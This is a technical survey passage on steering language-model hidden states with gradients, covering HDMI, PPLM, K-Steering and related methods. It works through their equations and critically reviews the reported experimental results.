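Every language model already contains a readout, the unembedding matrix, and one can take the gradient from that instead. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) used a model's own word probabilities to learn which few units of a hidden state to replace, and with what values. Khorasani and colleagues' later method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), requires no training.

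### The HDMI update

HDMI needs a text that stops just before the word of interest, and two tokens that could come next. The source token $\sigma$ is the one the model prefers, and the target token $\tau$ is the one that should replace it. After "The key", these could be "is" and "are". The method then works as follows:

1. Run the model up to layer $\ell$ and take the hidden state $h$ at the last position.
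2. Compute the gradient of the margin, $z_\tau - z_\sigma$, with respect to $h$.
3. Add $\alpha$ times the gradient to $h$, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ updates.
4. Put the altered state back at the same layer and position, and let the model finish its calculation.

If $h_k$ is the state after $k$ updates, the third step is

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \alpha\, \nabla_{h_k}(z_\tau - z_\sigma)$$

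The experiments used $\alpha = 1$ and $K = 30$. The margin theorem assumes a norm budget, but the update has no projection to enforce one, so the total distance the hidden state moves depends on how large the gradients are.

Often several words would be acceptable. For a plural subject, "are" and "were" are both fine, and "is" and "was" are both wrong. HDMI can then use a sum over each set:

$$\sum_{\tau \in T^+} z_\tau - \sum_{\sigma \in T^-} z_\sigma$$

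This objective can rise while one of the target logits falls, if the others gain enough. It also has a flaw when the sets differ in size. With two targets and one source, adding 1 to every logit raises the objective by 1 but changes no probability. The gradient then depends on an arbitrary choice of $W$, as it does with the target-only objective. Averaging over each set instead of summing would fix this.

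### A fixed direction at the last layer

Khorasani and colleagues intervene at the last layer by default. The gradient of the margin there is $d = w_\tau - w_\sigma$, which doesn't depend on $h$, so the direction from "is" to "are" is the same whatever text comes before. At this layer, the direction is therefore a fixed steering vector for each pair of words, although they describe it as computed separately for each instance. Computing it takes one subtraction and no backpropagation.

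Since the gradient never changes, $K$ steps add up to one longer step:

$$h_K = h + \alpha K d$$

Only the product $\alpha K$ matters, so 30 steps of size 1 give the same result as one step of size 30. The margin rises by $\alpha K \lVert d \rVert^2$. In pythia-1b, the average gap between the right and wrong verbs is 3.48. With $\alpha K = 30$, the step would close that gap for any two rows more than 0.34 apart. If the rows were 1 apart, the margin would rise by 30, which multiplies the odds of the target against the source by about ten trillion.

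The step also moves the logit of every other token by a fixed amount:

$$\Delta z_v = \alpha K\, w_v \cdot d$$

In the earlier example, "is" had the row $(1, 0)$, "are" had $(0, 1)$, "the" had $(-1, -1)$ and "were" had $(0.1, 0.9)$. With $\alpha K = 1$, the logit of "is" falls by 1, "are" gains 1, "were" gains 0.8 and "the" does not change. These changes are the same for every text, but the resulting word depends on the starting logits. If "were" led "are" by more than 0.2 before the step, it still leads afterwards.

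All of this assumes that the step comes after the final normalisation layer, as in the logit formula Khorasani and colleagues use. Before that layer, the gradient depends on $h$ again.

### How this differs from adding a bias to the logits

Adding $\alpha K\, w_v \cdot d$ to each logit gives exactly the same output as moving the hidden state. *SLOT* (2025) makes this equivalence explicit. It fits a vector $\delta$ to each prompt, adds it to the final hidden state at every position, and calls the resulting change in the logits, $W\delta$, the "Logit Modulation Vector".

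Last-layer vectors can also behave like token biases in practice. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

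The converse doesn't hold, because most logit biases have no equivalent change in the hidden state. Someone who edits the logits directly can raise "are" by 1, lower "is" by 1 and leave the rest of the vocabulary alone. Write this bias as $e_\tau - e_\sigma$, a vector with 1 for the target, −1 for the source and 0 for every other token. HDMI passes it through the unembedding matrix twice, once to get the gradient and once to get the logits:

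$$\Delta z = \alpha K\, W W^\top (e_\tau - e_\sigma)$$

*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) gives a way to see what gets lost. It splits any pattern of logit changes $g$ into two parts:

$$g = P_W\, g + (I - P_W)\, g$$

The matrix $P_W$ projects onto the patterns that some change in $h$ can produce. Multiplying the rest of a pattern by $W^\top$ gives zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient at the hidden state. Losing this part also changes the pattern's shape. In Llama-3.1-70B, Godey and Artzi found that the coefficient for the correct next word kept its sign, but the other large coefficients shrank considerably. Much of what remained was small changes spread across the vocabulary, which they describe as noise.

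This spillover is useful when the aim is a plural verb, because "were" rises along with "are", which a bias on "are" alone would not achieve. Editing the logits is better for swapping exactly one word.

#### A method that steers the logits directly

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes SWAI, a method that controls style, such as reading level or politeness, by changing the logits directly. SWAI first counts how often each token occurs in texts with the desired style and in other texts. Each token's score is the difference between its log-odds in the two groups, divided by an estimate of the standard error, which keeps rare tokens from getting extreme scores. When the model writes, SWAI adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 highest-scoring tokens among the 100 most probable next tokens. This multiplies their odds against the other tokens by about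 4.5 and leaves the ratios between the 50 tokens' probabilities unchanged.

In one respect, SWAI is more sensitive to context than HDMI at the last layer. It biases only tokens among its 100 candidates, which change with the text. HDMI applies the same shifts in every context, and a long enough step can make the target token score higher than the source token even where neither makes sense.

In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote news articles at one of three reading levels, and GPT-4o classified each text by level. Its classification matched the intended level in 84.5% of cases with SWAI and 37.1% with prompting alone, which is close to chance. The prompting baseline was weak because An and colleagues used a version of the model without instruction tuning. They also allowed longer texts for the higher levels, which may have made classification easier. That can't explain the whole result,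 though, because shuffling the scores among the tokens, with all other settings unchanged, lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 points. When the target was elementary, using the scores for advanced texts lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 9.5%.

Accuracy also depended on the size of the bias. It was only 64.7% with a bias of 1.0, and it declined above 1.5, where the bias began to favour words that fitted the style but not the sentence. Three human readers recognised the intended level less often than GPT-4o did, in 63% to 78% of cases depending on the level.

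An and colleagues compared SWAI with prompting and with two methods that adjust logits using additional trained models. They did not include any method that alters hidden states, and Khorasani and colleagues did not include any that alters logits, so neither comparison shows whether it is better to intervene on hidden states or on logits.

### What changes at earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the gradient depends on the text and can change direction as $h$ moves, so 30 small steps may not reach the same point as one long step. The logit shifts also vary between texts, so no fixed bias can reproduce them. Khorasani and colleagues give the formula for this case but leave the choice of layer to future work.

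Sinii and colleagues trained one vector for each layer of the Qwen model and measured the average change each caused in the final hidden state. The changes from earlier layers resembled one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, but their similarity to the change from the last-layer vector was only about 0.21. The vector at the second-to-last layer worked largely through the final feed-forward network. It favoured "To", and it also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may have kept the model from ending its work too early. Sinii and colleagues trained these vectors on a reward rather than a margin, so HDMI's steps may behave differently.

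Even at earlier layers, a steering direction's direct effect on the token scores seems to matter. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) multiplied steering directions by the unembedding matrix, skipping any remaining layers, and measured how much weight the target token received. This weight predicted which layer was best for steering, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.92.

Very large steps make the layers above almost irrelevant. Suppose the perturbation is $\alpha v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final hidden state, before the last normalisation, as

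$$h^{(L)} = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is everything that the later layers add. Those layers normalise their inputs, so $R(\alpha)$ stays within a fixed bound however large $\alpha$ becomes. Eventually $\alpha v$ outweighs it, and the intervention acts like a step at the last layer. An experimenter who wants to learn how the upper layers use a hidden state therefore has to keep the step moderate.

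### Looking ahead to later words

HDMI changes one prediction. If a user changes "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset", the word before it has to change too, but the model has already written it. Khorasani and colleagues designed a lookahead variant, LA-HDMI, for such cases. The user supplies a text and an edited version of it. The model then writes the text again from left to right, and at each word the method alters the last-layer hidden state to account for upcoming edits.

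The difficulty is getting a gradient from a later word to an earlier hidden state. A last-layer state can affect the rest of the text only through the token it produces, and choosing a token blocks the gradient. A slight change in the logits usually leaves the same token with the highest score, so the later text doesn't change and the derivative is zero. Where the highest-scoring token changes, the next input jumps from one embedding to another and the derivative doesn't exist. Random sampling has the same problem because it also selects a single token.

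LA-HDMI gets around this by feeding the model an average of all the tokens. If $E_v$ is the vector that the network looks up for token $v$ and $y_v$ is the token's probability, the next input is the expected embedding

$$m_t = \sum_v y_v E_v$$

If "he" has a probability of 0.7 and "we" has 0.3, the next input is 70% of the first vector plus 30% of the second. This mixture changes smoothly with the hidden state, so backpropagation can run from a later margin back along the chain

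$$h_t \rightarrow z_t \rightarrow y_t \rightarrow m_t \rightarrow h_{t+1}$$

#### Two temperatures

The model was not trained on mixtures of words. Khorasani and colleagues report that feeding it such mixtures soon ruins its fluency, even without any change to its hidden states. They therefore use two temperatures, which are numbers that divide the logits before the softmax. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top token.

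The forward pass uses a very low temperature, so each mixture is almost exactly the embedding of a single word, as in ordinary writing. But a low temperature nearly blocks the gradient again. For two tokens with logits of 2 and 1, the derivative of the first token's probability with respect to its logit is 0.197 at a temperature of 1 and about 430 times smaller at a temperature of 0.1. The gradient calculation therefore uses a separate temperature near 1. The drawback is that this gradient belongs to a blurred version of the future text, which the model doesn't process.

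Before each word, the objective adds up the margins for all edits within the next $S_{\max}$ tokens. To keep the unedited parts close to the original, it also adds the logit of the original next word, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The published formula includes this term even when the next word is one to be edited. In that case, $\lambda = 1$ would cancel the penalty on the old word and leave only the target's logit, which is the objective that HDMI was meant to improve on.

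#### The editing examples

In the simplest of three examples from Khorasani and colleagues, the user changed "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room." The model wrote "we were upset", which is grammatical but changes who left the room.

The second example used a prompt for a story about a girl who loves the stars, and the user replaced "girl" with "owl" and "stars" with "sun". The model wrote "the owl", which avoided the ungrammatical "a owl". The rest of the story changed much more. The original was about a girl named Luna who sneaked out at night, and the new one was about an owl named Hoot who left his nest early in the morning. One sentence in the new story was ungrammatical.

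The third example, in the appendix, is a failure. The user changed "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy who took his own bag. The model wrote "her own bag" but kept "the boy", and its next sentence began with "She". Khorasani and colleagues explain that the gradient can shrink almost to nothing on the way back to a distant word. "His" also comes six words after "boy", so the edit can't affect the choice of "boy" unless the window is long enough, with $S_{\max}$ at least seven.

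They take the "She" as a sign that the hidden state had come to encode the other gender, but there is a simpler explanation. The edits had stopped by the end of the sentence, so the change could affect later text only through the words already written. The model continued from "her own bag", as it might have done if the user had typed "her".

LA-HDMI has not been tested numerically. Khorasani and colleagues argue that the results for HDMI also hold for LA-HDMI because it applies HDMI locally. But those results concern single predictions, so they can't show whether an edit affects earlier words, which is the purpose of the variant. Khorasani and colleagues point out that no standard dataset exists for such edits, and that the results are sensitive to the window, both temperatures, the step size and $\lambda$.

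### What a changed verb shows

HDMI's objective is to raise the score of "are" over "is", so when it changes the verb, that is not in itself evidence that the model represents grammatical number. At the last layer, the margin between the two scores rises whether or not the model does. The same procedure would raise "banana" over "is" just as reliably, though those two words don't differ in grammatical number. Experiments with probes avoid this particular circularity because a step that changes the probe's answer may leave the verb unchanged.

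Khorasani and colleagues respond by measuring completeness and selectivity with validation probes that play no part in the intervention and are trained on separate data, never on altered hidden states. They select this data so that the property that should change is nearly independent of the one that should stay the same, such as the number of another nearby noun. This reverses the roles in the LSTM experiment of Giulianelli and colleagues, where a probe supplied the gradient and the model's verb was the test. HDMI did well by this measure, but Khorasani and colleagues did not evaluate it on the model's written output.

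The probes are independent in their data and weights, but perhaps less so in the information they use. Just before a verb, the last hidden state serves mainly to predict that verb. Plural subjects take plural verbs, so a probe trained to recognise plural subjects can succeed by detecting that a plural verb is coming. Moving the state towards "are" will then change the probe's output, even if the model's representation of the subject has not changed.

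The test sentences contain many different verbs, and a step from "locks" to "lock" changes the output of a probe trained on other verbs as well. This suggests that, in the last layer, the singular and plural forms of different verbs differ in a similar direction. It doesn't show how the model worked out whether the subject was singular or plural, which pythia-1b did mostly in earlier layers.

Experiments on robots give another reason not to infer too much from changed words. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) studied models that produce both text and a robot's movements from a shared hidden state. It compared steps along the gradients of text scores, including a margin, with steps along a gradient for the movement. The text steps mainly affected the text, whereas the movement steps could change what the robot did with little effect on the text.

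A more demanding test of grammatical number would use the model's scores for "is" and "are" to change the hidden state at the subject in an early layer. It would then check a word choice outside the objective, such as whether the model later writes "itself" or "themselves".

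## Steering generated text with a classifier's gradient

HDMI needs one word whose probability it can raise and another whose probability it can lower. That works for "is" and "are", but no pair of words can represent a topic like science or a cheerful tone, because text with either property can begin with almost any word. A differentiable classifier can score a whole passage for such a property, and its gradient can be used to change the hidden states while the model generates text. Dathathri and colleagues did this with Plug and Play Language Models, or PPLM, which they tested on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights.

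### Combining a language model with a classifier

A language model gives the probability $p(x)$ of a passage $x$. A classifier gives $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that the passage has some attribute $a$, such as a positive tone. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\, p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

The denominator is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A passage ranks high only if it is both plausible text and likely to have the attribute. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so one can add the gradients of the two terms.

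In principle, one could sample exactly from $p(x \mid a)$ by letting the model write freely and keeping each passage with probability $p(a \mid x)$. For a rare attribute, this would discard nearly every passage. PPLM instead changes the hidden states to make the model more likely to produce passages with the attribute. This does not guarantee that the passages follow $p(x \mid a)$.

PPLM writes each token as follows:

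1. GPT-2 processes the latest token, using the key-value cache for the earlier ones, and computes an output distribution.
2. The attribute model computes a score, $\log p(a \mid x)$.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the score back through GPT-2 to the cached keys and values, and the program adds a multiple of it to them.
4. The program repeats these steps with the changed cache, making 3 updates for a word list or 10 for a classifier.
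5. GPT-2 runs once more with the final cache. The program mixes the new distribution with the original one and draws the next token from the ten most probable.

If $\Delta H$ is the total change to the cache and $g$ is the gradient, each update is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

with a separate norm for each layer. The classifier version uses $\gamma = 1$, so every update has length $\alpha$ in each layer, however weak the gradient is.

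The existing words stay the same, but they influence later tokens differently. Dathathri and colleagues describe the changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". They got more fluent text with word lists by changing only the five most recent positions, but changed the whole history when using classifiers.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simpler attribute model is a list of words on a topic, such as "atom", "gravity" and "laboratory" for science. Its score is the log of the listed words' total probability:

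$$\log P_B = \log \sum_{v \in B} p_v$$

This needs no training. $P_B$ is the probability that the next word is on the list, which is only a proxy for the probability that the passage is about science.

The gradient at the last hidden state follows from the same derivation as for a single token. It is

$$\nabla \log P_B = \bar w_B - \bar w$$

where $\bar w_B$ is the average of the listed words' rows of $W$, weighted by their current probabilities, and $\bar w$ is the average over the whole vocabulary. PPLM then carries this gradient further back, to the cache. As with a single target word, related words rise too. In one passage steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list.

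The weighting may also lead to repetition. If "experiment" has a probability of 0.9% and the other listed words have 0.1% between them, "experiment" gets 90% of the weight in $\bar w_B$. The step then makes the word even more likely, and once it is in the text, the model may become more likely to repeat it. With the opening "The potato" and a step size of 0.01, PPLM wrote a fluent but inaccurate passage about research on the health effects of potatoes. At 0.05, the passage soon just repeated "experiment". Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens reduced this repetition. For word lists, Dathathri and colleagues also divide the gradient by its largest norm so far instead of its current norm, so that a weak gradient produces a short step.

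Sentiment is harder to capture in a list of words, so a classifier is used instead. It has a single layer, with about a thousand weights per attribute, and its input is the average of GPT-2's last-layer hidden states over a text. It was trained on film reviews, although the test passages began with phrases such as "The lake" or "The potato".

The classifier's input must also reflect the effect of the next token. Like LA-HDMI, PPLM feeds in an average embedding instead of a single token's, which gives a biased estimate of the next hidden state.

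### Keeping the text fluent

The first of PPLM's two safeguards subtracts a penalty from the score:

$$\log p(a \mid x) - 0.01\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the modified and unmodified output distributions. The penalty is light, since a divergence of 1 nat counts only as much as a 1% fall in the attribute's probability. It has no effect on the first update of a passage, because the two distributions are still identical and the divergence is at its minimum.

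The other safeguard works after the updates. If $\tilde p$ is the changed distribution and $p$ the original one, PPLM draws the next token from their weighted geometric mean:

$$p_{\text{final}} \propto \tilde p^{\,\rho}\, p^{\,1-\rho}$$

Values of $\rho$ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. A geometric mean penalises tokens to which either distribution gives almost no probability. Suppose the updates raise a token from 0.01% to 60%, and only one other token has any probability. With $\rho = 0.9$, the geometric mean gives the first token 36%, whereas an ordinary weighted average would give it 54%.

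### Gradient updates against picking the best of ten

A classifier can also steer text without a gradient, by picking the best of several passages the model writes. Dathathri and colleagues compared unmodified GPT-2 with this reranking, with gradient updates, and with both together. For reranking, GPT-2 wrote ten passages per batch. The program discarded repetitive ones, then kept the three highest-scoring passages if the target was a topic, or the single highest-scoring one if it was a sentiment. Nine annotators compared passages in pairs without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows the share of passages they judged to match the target.

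| Target | Unmodified | Reranking | Updates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, average of seven | 11.1% | 15.8% | 46.9% | 51.7% |
| Sentiment, average | 19.3% | 41.5% | 39.6% | 73.7% |
| Positive only | 3.7% | 28.1% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| Negative only | 34.8% | 54.8% | 37.8% | 72.6% |
| Clickbait | 36.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% | 60.7% |

Dathathri and colleagues conclude from the topic results, where the gap is large, that moving the hidden representations works better than reweighting the output. For sentiment, reranking did as well as the updates and produced much more fluent text. Updates alone cut the annotators' fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 on a scale of 1 to 5, while reranking alone gave 3.65 and using both gave 3.29. The loss was much smaller for topics, where updates alone lowered the rating from 3.60 to 3.39.

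Updates worked better than reranking for topics and for positive text, which GPT-2 rarely produced on its own. Reranking worked better for negative text and clickbait, which made up more than a third of the unmodified passages, and there the updates alone achieved almost nothing. Reranking can only choose from what the model already writes, which helps explain the difference. If 11.1% of independent passages are on topic, a perfect ranking that keeps three out of ten would still reach only about 36%, less than the updates achieved. Once the updates have made an attribute common, reranking has more suitable passages to choose from, which is probably why the two work so well together.

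Two of the figures for individual topics appear to be misprinted. The supplement gives 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers with updates alone, which would make the average 33.8%, not the reported 46.9%. Values of 47% and 58% would nearly match the reported average, so the decimal points are probably misplaced.

#### Comparisons with other methods

Another baseline, weighted decoding, changes the output probabilities directly. For topics, it multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11, equivalent to adding 2.4 to its logit. Annotators matched 35.7% of its passages to the topic, against 47.8% for PPLM with reranking. The gap may arise because weighted decoding doesn't boost related words outside the list. But the comparison included only one multiplier, and the result varied a lot by topic. On legal topics, weighted decoding reached 63.3%, compared with 40.6% for PPLM in the main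 experiment.

For sentiment, weighted decoding applied Bayes' rule one token at a time, multiplying each candidate token's probability by the classifier's score for the text with that token added. It reached only 18.9%, no better than the unmodified model, probably because one more word changes the score very little. PPLM used the same classifier, but it normalises the gradient, so even a weak gradient produces a full-length step.

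CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained to follow topic and style labels, performed about as well as PPLM. CTRL scored 50.0% on topic and 76.7% on sentiment, while PPLM scored 56.0% and 70.0%. PPLM's scores vary between comparisons because annotators judged it against a specific alternative each time.

### Reducing toxic output

To make GPT-2 less toxic, Dathathri and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier and moved the model's hidden state against the classifier's gradient. They used no reranking in this experiment, so any improvement came from the updates and the fluency safeguards. Four volunteers labelled the passages.

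The largest effect was on adversarial triggers, strings of words that an earlier attack had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. Across ten triggers, with 50 passages each, the share of toxic passages fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. It fell sharply for every trigger, and the drop is too large to be due to chance.

The evidence is much weaker for ordinary prompts, which were single words for ethnic or religious groups, again with 50 passages each. The number of toxic passages fell from 5 to 3 for Asian people and from 6 to 2 for Jewish people, but rose from 4 to 5 for Black people. None of these changes is statistically significant, and neither is the overall fall from 15 to 10 out of 150. Dathathri and colleagues state that the method works well on both kinds of prompt, but their results support this only for the triggers. They would have needed far more passages to detect a reduction from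 the ordinary prompts' starting rate of about 10%.

### The cost of a backward pass at every token

PPLM's main practical drawback is how much computation it takes. With the weights frozen, a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, and each update needs both. Three updates and a final forward pass therefore take about seven times as much computation as ordinary generation, and ten updates take at least 21 times as much. Generating ten passages to rank them multiplies the total by ten.

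One solution is to change only the output probabilities and leave the hidden states alone, as weighted decoding does. Three later methods, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, also do this, using separately trained models to determine how much each token's probability changes.

*Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021) used PPLM only to produce training data. Madotto applied PPLM to a conversational model and generated responses in each desired style from 1,000 dialogue histories. He then trained adapters, small additional layers, to produce similar responses while the original weights stayed fixed. With an adapter, the model can write in a style without any backward passes. Each adapter adds less than 1.5% to the number of weights. This approach is less flexible than using PPLM directly, because every new style needs its own data and training, whereas PPLM needs only a new classifier or word list.

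Many researchers abandoned the classifier's gradient. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), one of several recent accounts of this change, presents PPLM as an early method and later work as steering more directly, with fixed directions and differences between activations. The usual example is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the differences between hidden states from examples with and without a behaviour, then adds this average to the hidden state while the model writes. Applying it takes one vector addition per position.

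### K-Steering

A fixed vector pushes every hidden state in the same direction, and the vectors for different behaviours can cancel each other out when combined. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, returned to the classifier's gradient to get around both problems. Their method, K-Steering, trains one nonlinear classifier for all the behaviours and uses its gradient to compute a new direction for each hidden state.

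The classifier has two hidden layers of 256 units and one output score, $q_c(h)$, for each behaviour $c$. It learns from hidden states at the last position of labelled texts. The user then chooses a set $T^+$ of behaviours to encourage and a set $T^-$ to avoid, and the method steps down the gradient of

$$\mathcal{L}(h) = -\operatorname*{mean}_{c \in T^+} q_c(h) + \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in T^-} q_c(h)$$

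Like the earlier probe methods, the method backpropagates only through the classifier, so each step takes much less computation than PPLM's. For a hidden state with 3,072 components and six behaviours, the forward and backward passes through the classifier take about 1.7 million multiplications. Oozeer and colleagues point out that this is several orders of magnitude more than CAA's vector addition, but it is still under 0.1% of the computation needed to run a model with three billion weights.

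The gradient of one score shows what the nonlinearity adds. The classifier's hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, so

$$\nabla q_c = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2\, u_c$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the two hidden layers, $u_c$ holds the output weights for behaviour $c$, and the diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ have a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. As long as the same units stay active, the gradient is constant and the method adds a fixed steering vector. It changes direction only when a unit switches on or off.

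Two details of the published algorithm look unhelpful. First, if $T^-$ is empty, the loss contains only the target scores, so it has the same weakness as the target-only objective for tokens. Second, the loss averages over all positions, supposedly to take the whole sequence into account, but this only divides each position's gradient by the length of the text, because the classifier processes each position separately. With a fixed $\alpha$, every position moves half as far in a text twice as long.

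#### Results with tones and debate styles

Oozeer and colleagues built ToneBank, a set of questions that can be answered in several tones, such as expert, casual or concise, and DebateMix, a set of questions that can be argued in ten rhetorical styles. The baselines were CAA and deep causal transcoding (DCT), which learns 256 steering vectors without labels by modelling how changes at one layer affect a later one. For each method and combination of behaviours, they used binary search to find the largest step at which GPT-4o-Mini still judged the text coherent.

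Another classifier, which read the model's final layer, scored the methods. The table shows how much each method raised the probability of the desired tones on ToneBank. CAA raised it the most, followed by K-Steering.

| Tones at once | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.11, 0.37 | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.24, 0.46 |
| Two | 0.13, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.12, 0.09 |
| Three | 0.04, 0.09 | 0.00, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.07 |

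K-Steering also scored at least as high as DCT in every case. CAA scored higher than K-Steering for two tones on Mistral, although Oozeer and colleagues claim that K-Steering beat CAA throughout. The gains were small for three tones, the kind of case they designed the method for.

The scoring may favour K-Steering because the evaluation classifier had the same design and training procedure as the one that supplied the gradient, though it had different training data and read a different layer. Steps that exploit a quirk of such classifiers could raise K-Steering's score without changing the text much. As a check, GPT-4o-Mini rated the text for the 15 combinations where K-Steering's lead over CAA was largest. It rated K-Steering higher in 10 of them, when chance would give 7 or 8. The average ratings were 0.30 for K-Steering and 0.26 for CAA, on a scale of 0 to 1.

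On a small subset of MMLU, both models tested had the same accuracy with K-Steering as without steering, to three decimal places, regardless of the number of tones. CAA lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The exact match for K-Steering may mean that it preserves knowledge well, or that it hardly affected the answers to these questions.

K-Steering had no clear advantage in further experiments. When both methods acted on all layers, each scored close to 0.8 on a measure that combines the success and strength of steering, and neither scored consistently higher across six pairs of debate styles. Taking several gradient steps helped when the steps were small, but large steps soon made the text incoherent. The best step size varied by layer in Llama 3.2 3B, from 0.7 at layer 4 to 25 at layer 27.

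#### Removing a behaviour by reflection

For behaviours that the user only wants to avoid, Oozeer and colleagues propose a single operation. If $v$ is the gradient of the unwanted score, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h - 2\, \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Subtracting the component of $h$ along $v$ once would remove it. The formula subtracts it twice, which reverses the component and leaves the length of $h$ unchanged. If the component was positive, this pushes the hidden state away from the unwanted behaviour. But the formula also reverses a negative component, making it positive, which to first order raises the unwanted score.

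In tests on Llama 3.2 3B, the reflection scored higher than removing a difference-of-averages direction for 6 of the 10 debate styles. It tied or scored lower for all six tones, and its score for the expert tone was much lower (0.43 against 0.70).

### A less favourable comparison

The method came off worse when Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared it with CAA and their own method. ORBIT uses no gradients. It combines the contrastive directions for several behaviours into one subspace and rotates the hidden state towards the desired combination within it, keeping the vector's length the same. The comparison used ToneBank and a new set of personality traits that includes humour, empathy and deception. GPT-4o-Mini rated each response from 0 to 10. These are the ratings for a single tone or trait:

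| Model and target | Unsteered | CAA | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, tone | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tone | 4.10 | 6.88 | 4.10 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tone | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 | 6.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trait | 1.43 | 2.69 | 1.90 | 3.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trait | 1.29 | 2.89 | 1.45 | 3.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trait | 1.40 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.91 |

K-Steering scored below CAA in 17 of 18 comparisons, which included combinations of two and three targets, and tied in the other. Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B with ToneBank, but their results put the two methods in opposite orders.

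Ghasemi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best results from K-Steering. On Qwen, K-Steering barely changed the ratings or the coherence of the text, which suggests that the step was too small. They attribute the weak results on traits to the model's instruction tuning, which supposedly counteracts the steering, but they don't test this against the simpler explanation. A larger step probably wouldn't have fixed everything, though. On Llama 3.2 3B, K-Steering lowered coherence more than CAA did, from 90.4 to 83.6 out of 100 for a single tone, and still changed the tone less.

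The two studies also used different measures. K-Steering's clearest wins were on scores from a classifier that reads hidden states, and its losses were on ratings of the text. Ratings of the text matter more to anyone who wants to steer it, so the current evidence favours the simpler method.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. It describes seven attempts to steer a model towards correct answers, one of which followed the gradient of a probe's score. The steering changed the outputs, but none of the seven directions consistently raised the success rate on held-out questions.

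It is still possible that straight, fixed steps are too simple and that a classifier's gradient is just a poor way to improve on them. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network to supply the movement directly. Their method, FLAS, learns a velocity $v_\theta(h, t, c)$ for each hidden state $h$, time $t$ and concept $c$, and moves the hidden state by following

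$$\frac{dh}{dt} = v_\theta(h, t, c)$$

Like repeated K-Steering steps, FLAS can change direction as it moves the hidden state. The paths it learned were curved and differed from token to token. FLAS's training optimises the movement itself, whereas K-Steering's classifier learns only to recognise behaviours. On AxBench, a benchmark where asking for a concept in the prompt often beats steering, Jin and colleagues report that FLAS is the first learned method to outperform prompting consistently, including on concepts absent from its training.

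## Steering vectors found by gradient descent and reused

PPLM and K-Steering compute new gradients for every text they steer. Another approach is to find a single vector in advance by gradient descent on a set of example texts. The program then adds this vector to the hidden states of any new text, without a backward pass.

### Optimising one vector for many texts

Suppose we want a chat model to answer in rhyme, and we have a set $\mathcal D$ of prompts $x$ with rhyming answers $y$. We freeze the weights, choose a layer $\ell$, and use gradient descent to find the vector $v$ that makes these answers most probable:

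$$\min_v\ -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\ \sum_t \log p\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\ h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + v\right)$$

This is the usual training loss of a language model, but the only numbers that change are the components of $v$. If we add $v$ at every position $i$, the chain rule gives its gradient as a sum over positions and examples:

$$\nabla_v \mathcal L = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\ \sum_i \nabla_{h_i} \mathcal L$$

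If $v$ starts at zero, the first update is the sum of the steps we would take for each example separately. Suppose the steps for two examples are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. Their sum is $(2, 0)$, so the part they share adds up and the rest cancels. Later updates recompute the gradients with the current $v$ applied. Starting at zero works here, unlike in MELBO, because the loss normally has a nonzero gradient at $v = 0$.

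The choice of examples determines what $v$ encodes. If we train on a single rhyming answer about the sea, gradient descent can lower the loss by making the model talk about the sea. This is less likely with many answers on different subjects, because rhyme is the main thing they have in common. The choice of layer matters for the same reasons as in a single gradient step. We can add $v$ at every position, only while the model writes its answer, or at just one position, and a vector trained for one arrangement may not suit another. We can also limit the length of $v$, such as by shrinking it back to length $\varepsilon$ whenever an update makes it longer. Without a limit, $v$ can keep growing as long as the training loss falls, even if the hidden states become very unlike those of natural text.

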